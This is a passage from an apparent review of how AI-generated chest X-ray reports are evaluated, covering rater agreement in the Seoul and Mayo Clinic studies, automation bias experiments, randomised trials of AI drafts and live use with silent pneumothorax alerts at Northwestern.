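In 86.0% of cases, all three raters agreed on whether the AIRead report had a 3b miss. But if each had picked 5.3% of the reports at random as having a miss, all three would still have agreed in 0.947³ + 0.053³ = 85% of cases. Fleiss' kappa (κ), which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.069, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The raters therefore hardly agreed on which reports had serious misses, although they agreed on how rare such misses were.

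This makes the 5.3% less reliable, but AIRead would still have done better than the radiologists under a majority vote. The published totals show that at most nine of AIRead's 478 reports received a 3b from two or more raters, compared with at least 22 of the radiologists' reports.

The three raters agreed on whether the language was clear less often than expected by chance (κ = −0.097). For MedGemma, all three agreed in only 15.3% of cases, and one consistently gave its list-like reports low marks. The finding that Lingshu wrote more clearly than radiologists therefore depends heavily on who rated the reports.

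### Misses that the raters shared

The raters saw the X-ray but not the CT, so they could penalise a miss only if they noticed the finding themselves. One 66-year-old woman with fever had an X-ray that every reader considered normal. Her CT showed faint pale areas in both lungs that suggested pneumonia, but a report calling her X-ray normal would have earned a perfect score.

This happened in other cases too. AIRead's reports left out 57 lung opacities, 64 effusions and 71 nodules or masses that the CT showed, but the average rater gave only about 25 of its reports a 3b and 72 a 2b. Many of the missing findings must have been invisible on the X-ray or too small to matter, and it would be unfair to count those against any report-writing model. Others were probably visible but subtle, and missing early pneumonia affects the patient in much the same way whether or not the miss was understandable.

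Checking reports against CT helps separate good reports from those that merely satisfy another radiologist, but it limits the sample to patients who had a same-day CT. Doctors order these scans when they are worried or when the X-ray leaves a question unanswered. Only 16% of these patients had a normal CT, so the error rates don't apply to routine X-rays.

### MAIRA-X at the Mayo Clinic

Sharma and colleagues tested MAIRA-X under conditions closer to its intended use. The model received earlier X-rays and reports, side views and the reason for the exam when available. Nine Mayo Clinic radiologists, including three residents, rated its reports and the original ones without knowing the source. Each report received ratings from three of the nine. Half of the 600 studies followed the mix of patients expected in use. The other half all had tubes or catheters, and rare and misplaced ones were deliberately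 over-represented. Excluding studies with missing or invalid ratings left 561.

The raters marked each error as critical if it could affect the patient's care and as insignificant otherwise. They did not use RADPEER, and they were instructed to ignore style.

| Share of ratings | MAIRA-X | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| At least one critical error | 4.6% | 3.0% |
| At least one omission | 12.7% | 8.0% |
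| At least one error in a sentence | 12.3% | 11.0% |
| Acceptable without changes | 79.3% | 84.6% |

Unlike AIRead, MAIRA-X did slightly worse than radiologists on every measure, and it fell furthest behind on omissions. According to the abstract, 97.4% of MAIRA-X's sentences were acceptable, against 97.7% of the radiologists'. That comparison understates the gap because it doesn't count omissions. If a report has ten correct sentences but fails to mention a pneumothorax, all ten sentences still count as acceptable.

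These raters also disagreed, with more than 80% of the errors flagged by only one of the three. The three most senior radiologists then reviewed every report with a suspected critical error and decided by majority. With the doubtful errors discarded, the critical error rates fell to 3.1% for MAIRA-X and 1.2% for the radiologists. The gap in percentage points barely changed, but the model's rate was now about 2.6 times the radiologists' rate, up from 1.5 times.

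The reports were still weak on misplaced tubes. Sharma and colleagues advise radiologists to check every tube position on the image themselves, since a misplaced tube often needs immediate action. They did not measure reading time or whether a radiologist working from a machine-written draft would catch its errors.

### Radiologists' own error rates

Raters found a serious error in the radiologists' reports in 13.9% of ratings in Seoul and 3.0% at the Mayo Clinic. The patients, the length of the reports and the definition of a serious error all differed, so the gap is not a reliable measure of how careful each group was. At Mayo, raters found at least one error of any kind in the original report in about 15% of ratings, while in Seoul they identified a missed finding that was likely to matter in 30.3%.

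For the same reason, we can't rank models across studies. Sharma and colleagues compare MAIRA-X's critical error rate of 4.6% with 18% for Flamingo-CXR, an older system, but warn that the studies used different patients and raters and that the radiologists' rate in the older study is unknown. AIRead beat the radiologists in its own study and MAIRA-X didn't, even though AIRead's 5.3% looks slightly worse than MAIRA-X's 4.6%.

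### Acceptance and preference

Hong, Ham and colleagues (2025), *Diagnostic Accuracy and Clinical Value of a Domain-specific Multimodal Generative AI Model*, collected a much larger set of ratings. Four radiologists each rated reports on 2,145 chest X-rays, giving 8,580 ratings per source. They accepted the machine-written report in 70.5% of ratings and the radiologist-written report in 73.3%. Huang, Zhu and Ni (2026) cite these results in their systematic review, *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*. According to Lim and colleagues' supplement, the model was an early version of AIRead.

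Hong and colleagues also asked the raters to rank three reports on each X-ray: one by the specialised model, one by a radiologist and one by GPT-4V, an early general model from OpenAI. The specialised model's report came first in 60.0% of rankings, although the raters accepted its reports slightly less often than the radiologists'. EMJ's *Generative AI Model Could Enhance Reporting of Chest Radiographs* adds that the radiologist's report most often came second.

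Huang and colleagues report that raters found a missed finding in 18.5% of the model's reports and 17.8% of the radiologists', and a false finding in 11.3% and 9.7% respectively. (The review's text gives 1,527 as the count behind the 11.3%, but its table gives 971, which fits the percentage.) The raters preferred the model's reports, although these were no safer than the radiologists' on either measure.

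AuntMinnie's *Generative AI model shows promise in chest x-ray study* describes a case in which the model found a broken left collarbone that the radiologist's report didn't mention. The model also reported a pneumothorax that none of the three reference radiologists saw, and referred to a CT scan it had never received. A rater could reasonably prefer this report because it caught the fracture, but a doctor who believed the pneumothorax finding might put a needle or a drain into a healthy chest.

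Flamingo-CXR, from 2024, produced the best-known preference figures. Huang and colleagues report that at least half of the raters judged its reports equivalent to or better than the radiologists' in 77.7% of cases in one dataset and 56.1% in another. According to *ChestX-Transcribe*, the lower figure was for intensive care patients and the higher one for other inpatients and outpatients. Both figures count ties, and cases where raters split evenly, in the model's favour. If raters judged the two reports equivalent in 40% of cases and preferred the model's in 16%, the model would score 56% even though they preferred the radiologist's in the other 44%. Some reports from both the model and the radiologists contained clinically significant errors.

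The share of reports rated acceptable also depends on the threshold. In Seoul, 84.5% of AIRead's reports were acceptable when minor edits were allowed, and 58.2% when they were not. For the radiologists' reports, the shares were 74.3% and 43.5%. ReachMD's *Clinical Validation Of Generative AI For Chest Radiograph Reporting* (2026) describes another study in which 88.4% of machine-written reports met the looser standard, similar to the radiologists' share. Fewer were acceptable without revision, and most of the thoracic radiologists surveyed did not consider the reports reliable enough to replace their own.

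### Headline figures without a comparison

Smaller papers often give a single percentage for their own model and none for radiologists. *CPVB-RG* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 89.6% of its model's reports on 135 X-rays were "overall correct". That figure combines the 60.7% that were completely correct with the 28.9% that had omissions the reviewers considered minor. Of the remaining 14 reports, eight mixed correct and wrong statements or left out something important, and six had nothing correct in them. One radiologist made the first assessment and two others reviewed it, which is weaker than three independent ratings because the reviewers started from an existing verdict.

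*TransXplainRRG* (Mondal, Pham and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a radiologist's rating can depend on what the radiologist is asked to judge. A radiologist sorted 100 reports written by the paper's model by the risk to the patient. In 48 reports, an error could have caused immediate harm, often because the model had missed a tube or other device. Only 34 had no identifiable risk.

The team then had language models shorten the reports to their abnormal findings. The radiologist judged all 100 of GPT-4-Turbo's shortened reports safe. A shortened report would still omit any tube that the original draft didn't mention, so the radiologist was presumably checking only whether the shortening had lost or changed anything. Quoting "100% safe" without this context would be badly misleading.

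A second radiologist repeated the ratings. The two put only 55% of the original reports in the same risk category. For the degree of error in the shortened reports they agreed on 79%, which sounds better but isn't. Cohen's κ for two raters is:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The published κ of 0.095 implies that chance alone would have produced about 77% agreement, because most reports were rated "no error". The two radiologists agreed little on which reports had errors or how serious the errors were.

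Huang and colleagues reviewed 101 studies of machine-written medical reports, 36 of them on chest X-rays, and judged none to be at low risk of bias. They rated the certainty of the evidence on safety as very low.

### Comparison with automatic scores

Few studies give both blinded ratings and text scores for the same reports. In the Mayo Clinic study, which comes closest, Sharma and colleagues scored the original and machine-written reports against the raters' corrected versions. The word-overlap and clinical-content scores were high and similar for both, although the raters had found critical errors about one and a half times as often in the machine-written reports. Only a score designed for misplaced tubes was clearly lower for the machine-written reports.

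Lim and colleagues did not calculate text scores, but we can predict some of the results from the reports' lengths alone. Against a five-word reference, a candidate of n words can have a ROUGE-L of at most 2 × 5/(5 + n), even if it contains all five words in order. At the median lengths, the limit is 0.67 for AIRead, 0.27 for Lingshu and 0.04 for MedGemma. ROUGE-L might well rank AIRead best, as the raters did. But it would almost certainly rank Lingshu above MedGemma, although Lingshu had more than twice as many 3b misses.

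Published scores from other test sets only partly match the Seoul ratings. MedVersa is among the leaders on most of the ReXrank scores, but in Seoul it was fourth of the five models on 3b misses, slightly behind MAIRA-2. However, the test conditions differed. MAIRA-2's developers had given it earlier exams. When Mondal and colleagues withheld them on a different set of Boston X-rays, its BLEU-4 was 0.035 instead of the published 0.231, and its RadGraph F1 was 0.110 instead of 0.346. MAIRA-2 also had no earlier exams in Seoul, and the raters there found it weak. Its scores and ratings agree only when both come from similar conditions.

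Scoring higher than a rival does not guarantee safety. TransXplainRRG beat MAIRA-2 on GREEN in that test, by 0.327 to 0.245, but its reports carried an immediate risk in 48 of 100 cases.

### Rare dangerous errors

Blinded ratings are best at measuring common errors. The Seoul study had only nine patients with a pneumothorax. AIRead's reports mentioned seven of them, so its true detection rate could be from 40% to 97%. Hong and colleagues had 190 pneumothoraces, of which their model found 181, giving a narrower range of roughly 91% to 97%. But finding 190 cases among patients like those in Seoul would require about 10,000 people.

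Comparing two sources is even harder. If radiologists make a dangerous error in 1% of reports and a model does in 1.5%, a study with independent samples would need about 7,700 reports from each source to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Neither the Seoul study nor the Mayo Clinic study had even a tenth as many patients, and having more radiologists rate the same reports does not add any new cases of pneumothorax.

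## Experiments with radiologists working from AI drafts

The raters in Seoul and at the Mayo Clinic judged uncorrected AI reports, but only the report that a radiologist signs affects the patient. A radiologist may fix a bad draft, but one who trusts the draft may miss a pneumothorax they would have seen without it. No score for the draft can predict which will happen, so researchers have to give radiologists drafts and check the signed reports.

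### A pilot with deliberate errors

Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, ran an early experiment of this kind, using chest CT scans instead of X-rays. Three readers (one board-certified radiologist and two residents) each reported the same 20 scans. They started half their reports from a draft and the other half from a standard template describing a normal chest.

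GPT-4, rather than a report-writing model, produced the drafts by inserting the findings of the original report into a normal template. For half the scans, it also introduced one to three errors, such as an invented or missing finding. The software highlighted every abnormal finding in a draft, whether or not it was correct.

Median reporting time fell 24%, from 573 seconds with the template to 435 with a draft, though one reader's mean time rose from 947 to 1,015 seconds. An independent radiologist found an average of 0.27 clinically significant errors per report with drafts and 0.38 with the template. Acosta and colleagues conclude that drafts can speed up reporting without loss of accuracy, but they ask for larger studies.

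The experiment was far too small to establish the second half of that conclusion. It produced 30 reports with drafts and 29 with the template, and the error counts had standard deviations of 0.52 and 0.78. The standard error of the difference is therefore:

√(0.52²/30 + 0.78²/29) = 0.17

The difference of −0.11 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.45 to +0.23. Drafts might prevent almost half an error per report, or they might add almost a quarter of one, which would be 60% more errors than with the template. Even this interval is too narrow, because it treats the 59 reports as independent although they come from three readers and 20 scans. For an 80% chance of detecting an increase of 0.1 errors per report, a trial with the same spread would need:

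n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.52² + 0.78²) / 0.1² ≈ 690 reports per arm

The pilot provides even less evidence about the planted errors, because only about 15 of the 30 reports started from a draft that contained one. If the readers had corrected all 15 drafts, the true share of such drafts left uncorrected could still be as high as 20%.

The template is also a lenient comparison, because it is wrong for every patient with an abnormality, and a reader who overlooks the abnormality leaves a false "normal" sentence in the report. An AI draft could do as well as the template and still be less safe than a report dictated from scratch. Four of the seven authors work part-time for a2z Radiology AI, and one of them co-founded it.

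### Time and accuracy on chest X-rays

The largest time saving on chest X-rays comes from *Value of Using a Generative AI Model in Chest Radiography Reporting* (2025), by Hong's group, which is separate from their paper on the blinded ratings described earlier. In *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, Diaz-Perdomo, Losada-Peña and colleagues (2026) report that average reading time in this study fell from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds when radiologists had a machine-written preliminary report. Sensitivity, the share of real findings that the readers reported, rose for several findings. For a widened mediastinum (the space between the lungs), it rose from 84.3% to 90.8%.

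AuntMinnie's *Generative AI model validated in chest x-ray study* reports that five radiologists read 758 X-rays and that the model was AIRead, from Soombit.ai. In their review, Diaz-Perdomo and colleagues give 756 X-rays and name the model as KARA-CXR, from Kakao Brain. Those details match a later paper by the group that ran the study, so Diaz-Perdomo and colleagues may have confused the two papers.

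The review also notes that the corresponding author disclosed employment with the model's developer. It rates the reference standard at high risk of bias because the team treated a public dataset's labels as the truth. If those labels share the drafts' errors, accepting a wrong draft counts as an improvement.

In the later paper, drafts cut reading time by about a quarter, according to Applied Radiology's *AI-Generated Radiology Reports Show Promise in Reducing Reading Times* (2025). The share of drafts that radiologists approved without edits also rose during the study. Radiology Business's *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports* quotes the researchers' view that this suggests growing confidence in the drafts. They may be right, but greater confidence is only good if the quality of the drafts justifies it. If the drafts didn't improve during the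 study, the radiologists were either editing too much early on or too little later, and we can't tell which from the approval rate.

Pellegrini, Özsoy and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, tested software that suggested the next few words as the radiologist typed, rather than supplying a finished draft. It showed a suggestion only when the model's confidence was above 0.5, and the radiologist either pressed Tab to accept it or kept typing. Three radiologists each reported 50 Boston X-rays twice, once with the suggestions and once without.

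| Radiologist | Suggestions accepted | Writing time without AI | Writing time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 72 s | 52 s |
| 2 | 66% | 143 s | 127 s |
| 3 | 41% | 134 s | 147 s |
| All | 59% | 114 s | 105 s |

The overall time saving of 7.8% could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Pellegrini and colleagues found a statistically significant saving of 18% on "complex" reports, but they defined these as the reports that had taken longest to write without AI, which almost guarantees a saving. Some of those reports took long because of an interruption or a slow start, and would have gone faster the second time with or without AI. The same effect, regression to the mean, would make the quick reports look slower with AI, and they did take 13% longer.

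The measured time also ran only from the first keystroke to the last, so it probably excludes any time the radiologists spent reviewing the model's list of proposed findings before they began typing.

Pellegrini and colleagues judged the quality of these reports by comparing them with the original Boston reports, using the flawed automatic scores discussed earlier, and did not count errors. With AI, BLEU-1 rose from 0.25 to 0.27 and ROUGE-L from 0.22 to 0.24, while CheXbert F1 fell from 0.40 to 0.37, a drop that could easily be due to chance. The model was trained on Boston reports, so it would be expected to make the wording more like theirs. These results are not evidence that reports written with AI were as safe as those written without it.

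### A randomised comparison in three Chinese hospitals

Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, randomly assigned 20 junior radiologists to work with or without drafts from Janus-Pro-CXR, a small model that runs on a laptop. For each of 296 patients, one radiologist from each group wrote a report, and a senior radiologist revised the reports before the hospital issued a final version. Five experienced radiologists rated the junior radiologists' reports.

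| Measure | Without drafts | With drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Report quality (1 to 5) | 4.12 | 4.36 |
| Agreement score based on RADPEER (higher is better) | 4.14 | 4.30 |
| Time per report | 147.6 s | 120.6 s |
| Pneumonia diagnosed | 36.1% | 52.4% |

The 18.3% time saving is close to the 15.5% that *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) measured in live use. A majority of the raters preferred the uncorrected draft to the unaided radiologist's report in only 30.4% of cases. When the junior radiologists had a draft to edit, their reports won 54.3% of the comparisons. With 296 patients, the confidence interval is roughly 49% to 60%, so it is uncertain whether raters preferred the assisted reports, even though those reports had a higher average quality score.

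The analysis also overstates the precision of the results. Bai and colleagues randomised radiologists but analysed the patients as if each were an independent test of the drafts. Some radiologists are faster than others, as Pellegrini and colleagues' table shows. If radiologists' average times have a standard deviation of 30 seconds, the difference between two groups of ten has a standard error of 30 × √(2/10) = 13 seconds. The saving of 27 seconds would then have a confidence interval from about −1 to 55 seconds, instead of the published 19 to 35.

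The pneumonia figures are the most worrying. Both groups saw the same patients, yet the group with drafts diagnosed pneumonia in about 48 more of them. Bai and colleagues suggest that the drafts gave junior radiologists the confidence to turn vague observations into definite diagnoses. The drafts may have prevented many missed diagnoses, or they may have led radiologists to overdiagnose pneumonia, in which case some patients may have received antibiotics they didn't need. Finding out which happened would require CT scans or follow-up. The study's reference standard was instead the hospitals' final reports, which senior radiologists had written by revising the reports being tested.

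### Automation bias

The average effect of a draft reveals little about how a wrong draft affects radiologists. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when one's own reading would have been right. A radiologist may accept a finding that isn't there or overlook a real one because the draft omits it.

The clearest estimate comes from breast screening. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign mammograms to BI-RADS categories, a standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists saw a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI system. According to *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), the suggestions were right for the first 10 mammograms, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

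| Radiologists | Correct rating, right suggestion | Correct rating, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures do not transfer directly to chest X-ray drafts. The fall in accuracy is measured between readings with right and wrong suggestions, without an unaided baseline, so it combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. The suggestion was wrong in 30% of the test cases, far more often than in clinical use, and no patient depended on the answer. A BI-RADS category is also a single choice on a scale where neighbouring categories can be hard to separate. A chest X-ray draft contains many statements, and a radiologist may find a large invented effusion much easier to reject than a slightly wrong category.

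Experience may protect readers from AI errors more in other tasks. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in the arteries, in brain scans. Inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings when the AI marked a false aneurysm, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI.

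Omissions are a particular danger in drafts because there is no false sentence for the reader to notice. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking experiment in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% when they worked alone and 39% with the AI. This comparison does include unaided reading, but the sample was small and the researchers deliberately chose a set of cases with many AI errors.

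### Wrong advice on chest X-rays

In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) had six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times and decide whether each patient needed a follow-up CT. The first session had no AI. In the other three, the team supplied sham AI results, 12 of them deliberately wrong (eight false alarms and four misses). Wrong results raised the radiologists' false-positive rate, according to *Educational insights of artificial intelligence assisted chest radiograph interpretation*.

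Readers don't seem to trust machines more than people. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI system or a human expert. A resident's draft could therefore mislead a senior radiologist too, so the fair comparison for a machine-written draft is often a human-written one.

Correct advice can help readers, especially those who are not specialists. Morton's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* describes an experiment by Susanne Gaube's group in which physicians received correct advice on chest X-rays, with annotations on the image. Internal medicine and emergency physicians diagnosed significantly better with the annotations. Radiologists became more confident, but their small gain in accuracy was not statistically significant.

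An online experiment in 2022 gave 220 physicians in the United States both correct and incorrect advice on chest X-rays. The group included 132 radiologists, and most of the physicians were still in training. Each physician read eight X-rays from the Boston collection and then received advice, which was correct for about six cases and wrong for two. Radiologists had written the advice, but it was presented as coming from an AI system with expert-level performance.

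Two of the eight X-rays showed a pneumothorax. When the advice correctly identified it, 297 of 313 answers (95%) were right. When the advice incorrectly gave the diagnosis as pneumonia in the lower part of a lung, only 26 of 115 answers (23%) were right. Because nobody recorded a diagnosis before seeing the advice, we don't know how many of these physicians would have missed the pneumothorax anyway. But so few answers were right after the wrong advice that inspecting the image was clearly not enough of a safeguard.

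### Do boxes and heat maps make wrong advice more convincing?

Developers often present a marked region as a way for radiologists to check the model. The marking may also make a wrong statement more persuasive, and the marked region may not be the part of the image that determined the model's output.

The online experiment compared two ways of explaining the advice. Roughly half of the physicians saw a box around the suspicious area, and the others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease next to the patient's.

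| Advice | Correct answers with a box | Correct answers with an example X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Boxes clearly helped when the advice was correct. When it was wrong, the 2.5-point drop with boxes could be due to chance. Treating every answer as independent gives a confidence interval from about 11 points worse with boxes to 6 points better.

The researchers also measured how quickly physicians aligned their diagnosis with the advice, and boxes raised this measure even when the advice was wrong. This is a reason for concern because it shows that boxes encourage people to follow advice with less checking. But the measure combines agreement with speed, so it doesn't show that boxes lead to many more wrong diagnoses. No group received advice without an explanation, so the experiment also can't show whether a box is worse than plain text.

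When a draft's diagnosis is wrong, an accurate box could mislead a radiologist more than a misplaced one. *Fool Me Once* (2024) compares textual and visual explanations in medical imaging and reports that correct explanations of wrong advice misled users into agreeing with it. Suppose a draft attributes a pale area to pneumonia when the lung has partly collapsed. A misplaced box may make the radiologist suspicious, but a box that exactly surrounds the pale area gets a perfect overlap score and seems to confirm the diagnosis.

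In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) did record answers before any AI feedback. They tested 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers (the professionals who take X-rays) on images of the arm and hand. Participants first judged each image unaided, then saw a heat map, and finally saw the AI's decision on whether the examination was abnormal. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

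| Group | AI decision | Before AI | After heat map | After AI decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Right | 44.3 | 40.8 | 57.3 |
| Students | Wrong | 59.0 | 53.3 | 49.4 |
| Qualified radiographers | Right | 50.5 | 52.6 | 65.2 |
| Qualified radiographers | Wrong | 68.6 | 65.5 | 64.3 |

When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 9.6 points among students and 4.3 among qualified radiographers. More than half of each fall came from the heat map, which participants saw before the AI's decision. These falls were not statistically significant, but the harm from heat maps on abnormal images was. The conditions were also very different from those in a reading room, as 43% of participants used a mobile phone and the AI was right on little more than half of the examinations.

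### How an average gain can hide harm

Rainey and colleagues' students gained 4.4 points overall, although wrong AI decisions cost them more than twice that much. The published averages fit an AI that was right on 13 of the 21 examinations (the text says 12), which gives:

13/21 × 13.0 − 8/21 × 9.6 = +4.4

The same can happen with drafts. Let e be the rate of dangerous errors without drafts, g the rate when the draft is right, u the share of dangerously wrong drafts that a radiologist signs without correcting, and q the share of drafts that are dangerously wrong. The overall rate with drafts is:

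(1 − q) × g + q × u

Suppose 5% of AI drafts are wrong, and radiologists make dangerous errors in 2% of reports without a draft, 1% with a correct draft and 20% with a wrong one. In 1,000 reports, they would make 20 dangerous errors without drafts and 19.5 with them, so an average would show a tiny improvement. But 10 of the 19.5 would come from the 50 patients with wrong drafts. If those patients' X-rays are no harder to read than the rest, only one of the 50 would have had a dangerous error without the draft.

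Drafts do more harm than good once q exceeds (e − g)/(u − g), which is 5.3% in this example. If radiologists missed the error as often as the physicians in the online experiment missed the pneumothorax (77%), the limit would be 1.3%. The value of drafts therefore depends as much on how well radiologists catch errors as on how often the drafts contain them.

The benefit of AI support can still outweigh automation bias, as breast screening shows. Sánchez reports results from a Swedish trial that randomised 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard reading. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, with no increase in cancers surfacing between screening rounds. Radiologists there are presumably as open to wrong suggestions as those Dratsch and colleagues tested, but a good system makes far fewer wrong suggestions. No chest X-ray draft has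 passed a comparable test in these experiments.

### The trial that would settle it

A decisive trial would need to report results for wrong drafts separately, which requires many of them. Suppose radiologists working alone miss 20% of a set of difficult but important findings, and a draft that omits the finding raises the miss rate to 30%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the trial would need about 290 readings in each arm. At the 3.1% rate of critical errors that senior radiologists confirmed in MAIRA-X's reports, researchers would need about 9,400 ordinary drafts to collect 290 wrong ones.

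Planting errors in the drafts reduces the number of readings needed, but a radiologist who finds a mistake in every second draft, as in the pilot, will probably check more carefully than one who finds a mistake in every thirtieth. An error rate of about 5% would be a reasonable compromise, and the trial would then need 5,800 readings with drafts, or 29 radiologists reading 200 each, with ten wrong drafts per radiologist. Some radiologists are more easily misled than others, so the ten results from one person are not fully independent. A modest correlation of 0.05 between them would multiply the number of readings needed by 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45, and the trial would need 42 radiologists.

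Most of the X-rays should have the same mix of normal and abnormal cases as everyday practice, or the measured time savings will not apply there. The drafts with errors should include both missed and invented findings, and concentrate on findings that change treatment, such as pneumothorax, misplaced tubes and nodules. Ordinary sampling would not supply enough of these errors. A comparison group of radiologists would read the same X-rays without drafts, and CT or follow-up would establish what each patient had.

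Researchers could not deliberately omit a pneumothorax from a report that guides a real patient's care, so this trial would have to use old X-rays. Whether drafts raise or lower the total number of dangerous errors in routine work is a separate question. Answering it would still take thousands of signed reports in each arm, as with blinded ratings, and more to allow for differences between radiologists.

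## AI-drafted reports in hospital use and under regulation

A hospital that uses drafts in routine work can collect thousands of signed reports, far more than most experiments, but it usually has less control over which X-rays get a draft. From November 2023 to April 2024, Huang and colleagues at Northwestern Medicine, a 12-hospital system based in Chicago, ran what they believe was the first study of this kind. They are a different team from the reviewers of the same name.

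### Live use at Northwestern

The team built its own model, which writes reports for X-rays of any body part. It is small by current standards, with a text decoder of 125 million parameters. Its inputs are the new X-ray, one earlier exam for comparison, the reason for the exam and the name of the radiologist who will read it, which presumably helps the model imitate that radiologist's style. The model produced a draft in a median of 3 seconds. Radiologists could load the draft as a template in their usual reporting software, then edit and sign it.

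Radiologists used AI drafts to report 11,980 X-rays, of which 9,791 were of the chest. Huang and colleagues compared these readings with 11,980 that the same radiologists had done shortly before they first used a draft. The average time per report fell by 15.5%, from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds. Given the margin of error, the true saving is between 8 and 51 seconds. Radiologists who had no drafts did not get faster over the same period, so a general trend cannot explain the result. Leaving out any one radiologist made little difference to the result.

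The paper reports a total saving of over 63 hours, although saving 29.4 seconds on each of 11,980 readings would add up to 98 hours. The heaviest users may have saved less time per reading than the others, which could explain the difference. The 12 chest readers averaged 816 X-rays each, but the median was only 202, so a few people read most of the X-rays.

A more serious problem is that radiologists chose when to load a draft. The earlier readings were consecutive, so they included both easy and hard X-rays. If radiologists loaded drafts mostly for X-rays that looked simple, or gave up on bad drafts and dictated those reports themselves, the drafts would seem more accurate and more time-saving than they were. The control group doesn't correct for this, because its members never had that choice.

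### What "no difference" can rule out

Other radiologists rated the quality of 800 of the signed reports without knowing which had started as AI drafts. Half were chest reports, 200 with a draft and 200 without. The lower two grades on the four-grade scale meant that the rater disagreed with a critical finding, one that would change the patient's immediate care. Huang and colleagues detected no difference in accuracy between reports with and without drafts.

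That result rules out a collapse in quality. If one in five draft-assisted chest reports had been dangerously wrong, the raters would have had about 40 of them to find. But the comparison could still have missed a smaller, important rise in errors. Suppose 3% of chest reports written without a draft contain a critical error, as the Mayo Clinic raters found for radiologists' reports, or six in 200. If the draft group also had six, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −3.3 to +3.3 percentage points, so drafts could still be doubling the error rate. With a sample of this size, the rate would have to rise from 3% to about 10% to have an 80% chance of being detected. Comparing all four grades is more sensitive than counting critical errors, but much of the extra sensitivity comes from disagreements about minor findings.

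The raters also agreed poorly. All of them gave the same accuracy grade to 64.5% of the chest reports, which sounds good, but Kendall's W was only 0.37. This statistic measures agreement among several raters, and 1 means that they rank the reports identically. With four raters, even unrelated rankings give a W of about 0.25. The average correlation between two raters is:

r = (4W − 1)/3 = (4 × 0.37 − 1)/3 = 0.16

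Agreement on the quality of the writing was indistinguishable from chance (W = 0.29, r = 0.05), though Huang and colleagues call it "fair agreement". Ratings this noisy make it harder to detect a real difference between two groups of reports.

The team also counted addenda, the corrections that radiologists attach to a report after signing it, and found 17 in the reports with drafts and 16 in those without. The ratio is 1.06, with a confidence interval from about 0.5 to 2.1, so reports with drafts could plausibly have half as many corrections as those without, or twice as many.

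Addenda also miss most errors, because someone has to notice an error before correcting it. Senior radiologists at the Mayo Clinic confirmed a critical error in 1.2% of radiologists' reports. At that rate, 11,980 reports would contain about 144 critical errors, nine times the number of addenda. This comparison is rough because the two hospital systems and the definitions differ.

### Silent alerts for pneumothorax

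For 80 days, Huang and colleagues also had software search each new draft for any unexpected pneumothorax that needed urgent attention. The software was designed to ignore small, harmless ones and patients who had just had chest surgery. In this silent test, the system recorded its alerts but didn't show them to doctors.

It covered 97,651 X-rays and produced 78 alerts, about one a day. Of these, 56 matched a pneumothorax in the radiologist's final report. The final reports contained 33 cases that met the criteria for an alert and led the radiologist to contact the patient's doctors. The system flagged 24 of them, a sensitivity of 72.7%, but with so few cases the true figure could be anywhere from 56% to 85%. Specificity was 99.9%, which is easy to achieve for such a rare event, since software that never raised an alert would have a specificity of 100%.

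In eight of the nine missed cases, the radiologist had described the pneumothorax as small, suspected or uncertain. This makes the misses more understandable, but the radiologist had still thought each case worth a call. The drafts for these patients stated that there was no significant pneumothorax. A radiologist working from such a draft would have to notice a faint finding that contradicts the text, and automation bias makes that harder.

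The true number of misses may also be higher, because the model was judged against the final reports. A pneumothorax that both the model and the radiologist overlooked counts as a correct negative.

Live alerts could reach doctors sooner than radiologists' calls. The system's alerts were available a median of 24 seconds after the exam, while radiologists called after a median of 24.5 minutes. The system also flagged some cases with much longer delays. One patient with a large pneumothorax went home from the emergency department because the preliminary reading had missed it, and the hospital called the patient back six hours later. In another case, the medical team learned of a pneumothorax only after the patient's oxygen level had dropped, 11 hours after the X-ray. A live alert might well have helped both patients, but the test was silent, so it is unknown how doctors would have responded.

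### Twelve seconds for a normal X-ray

A hospital in Singapore reported a much larger time saving from a different kind of software. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, Sridharan, Png and colleagues (2026) had eight radiologists report 1,054 chest X-rays in the usual way, then report the same X-rays with AI at least four weeks later.

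The software puts findings into a structured template rather than writing free text. A detection program, Lunit INSIGHT CXR, looks for ten findings and sorts the X-rays by urgency. Each finding appears as a tag with a heat map and a probability, and the radiologist accepts or rejects it. Accepted findings go into the template, and the radiologist can type in anything else, such as a catheter or a bone lesion.

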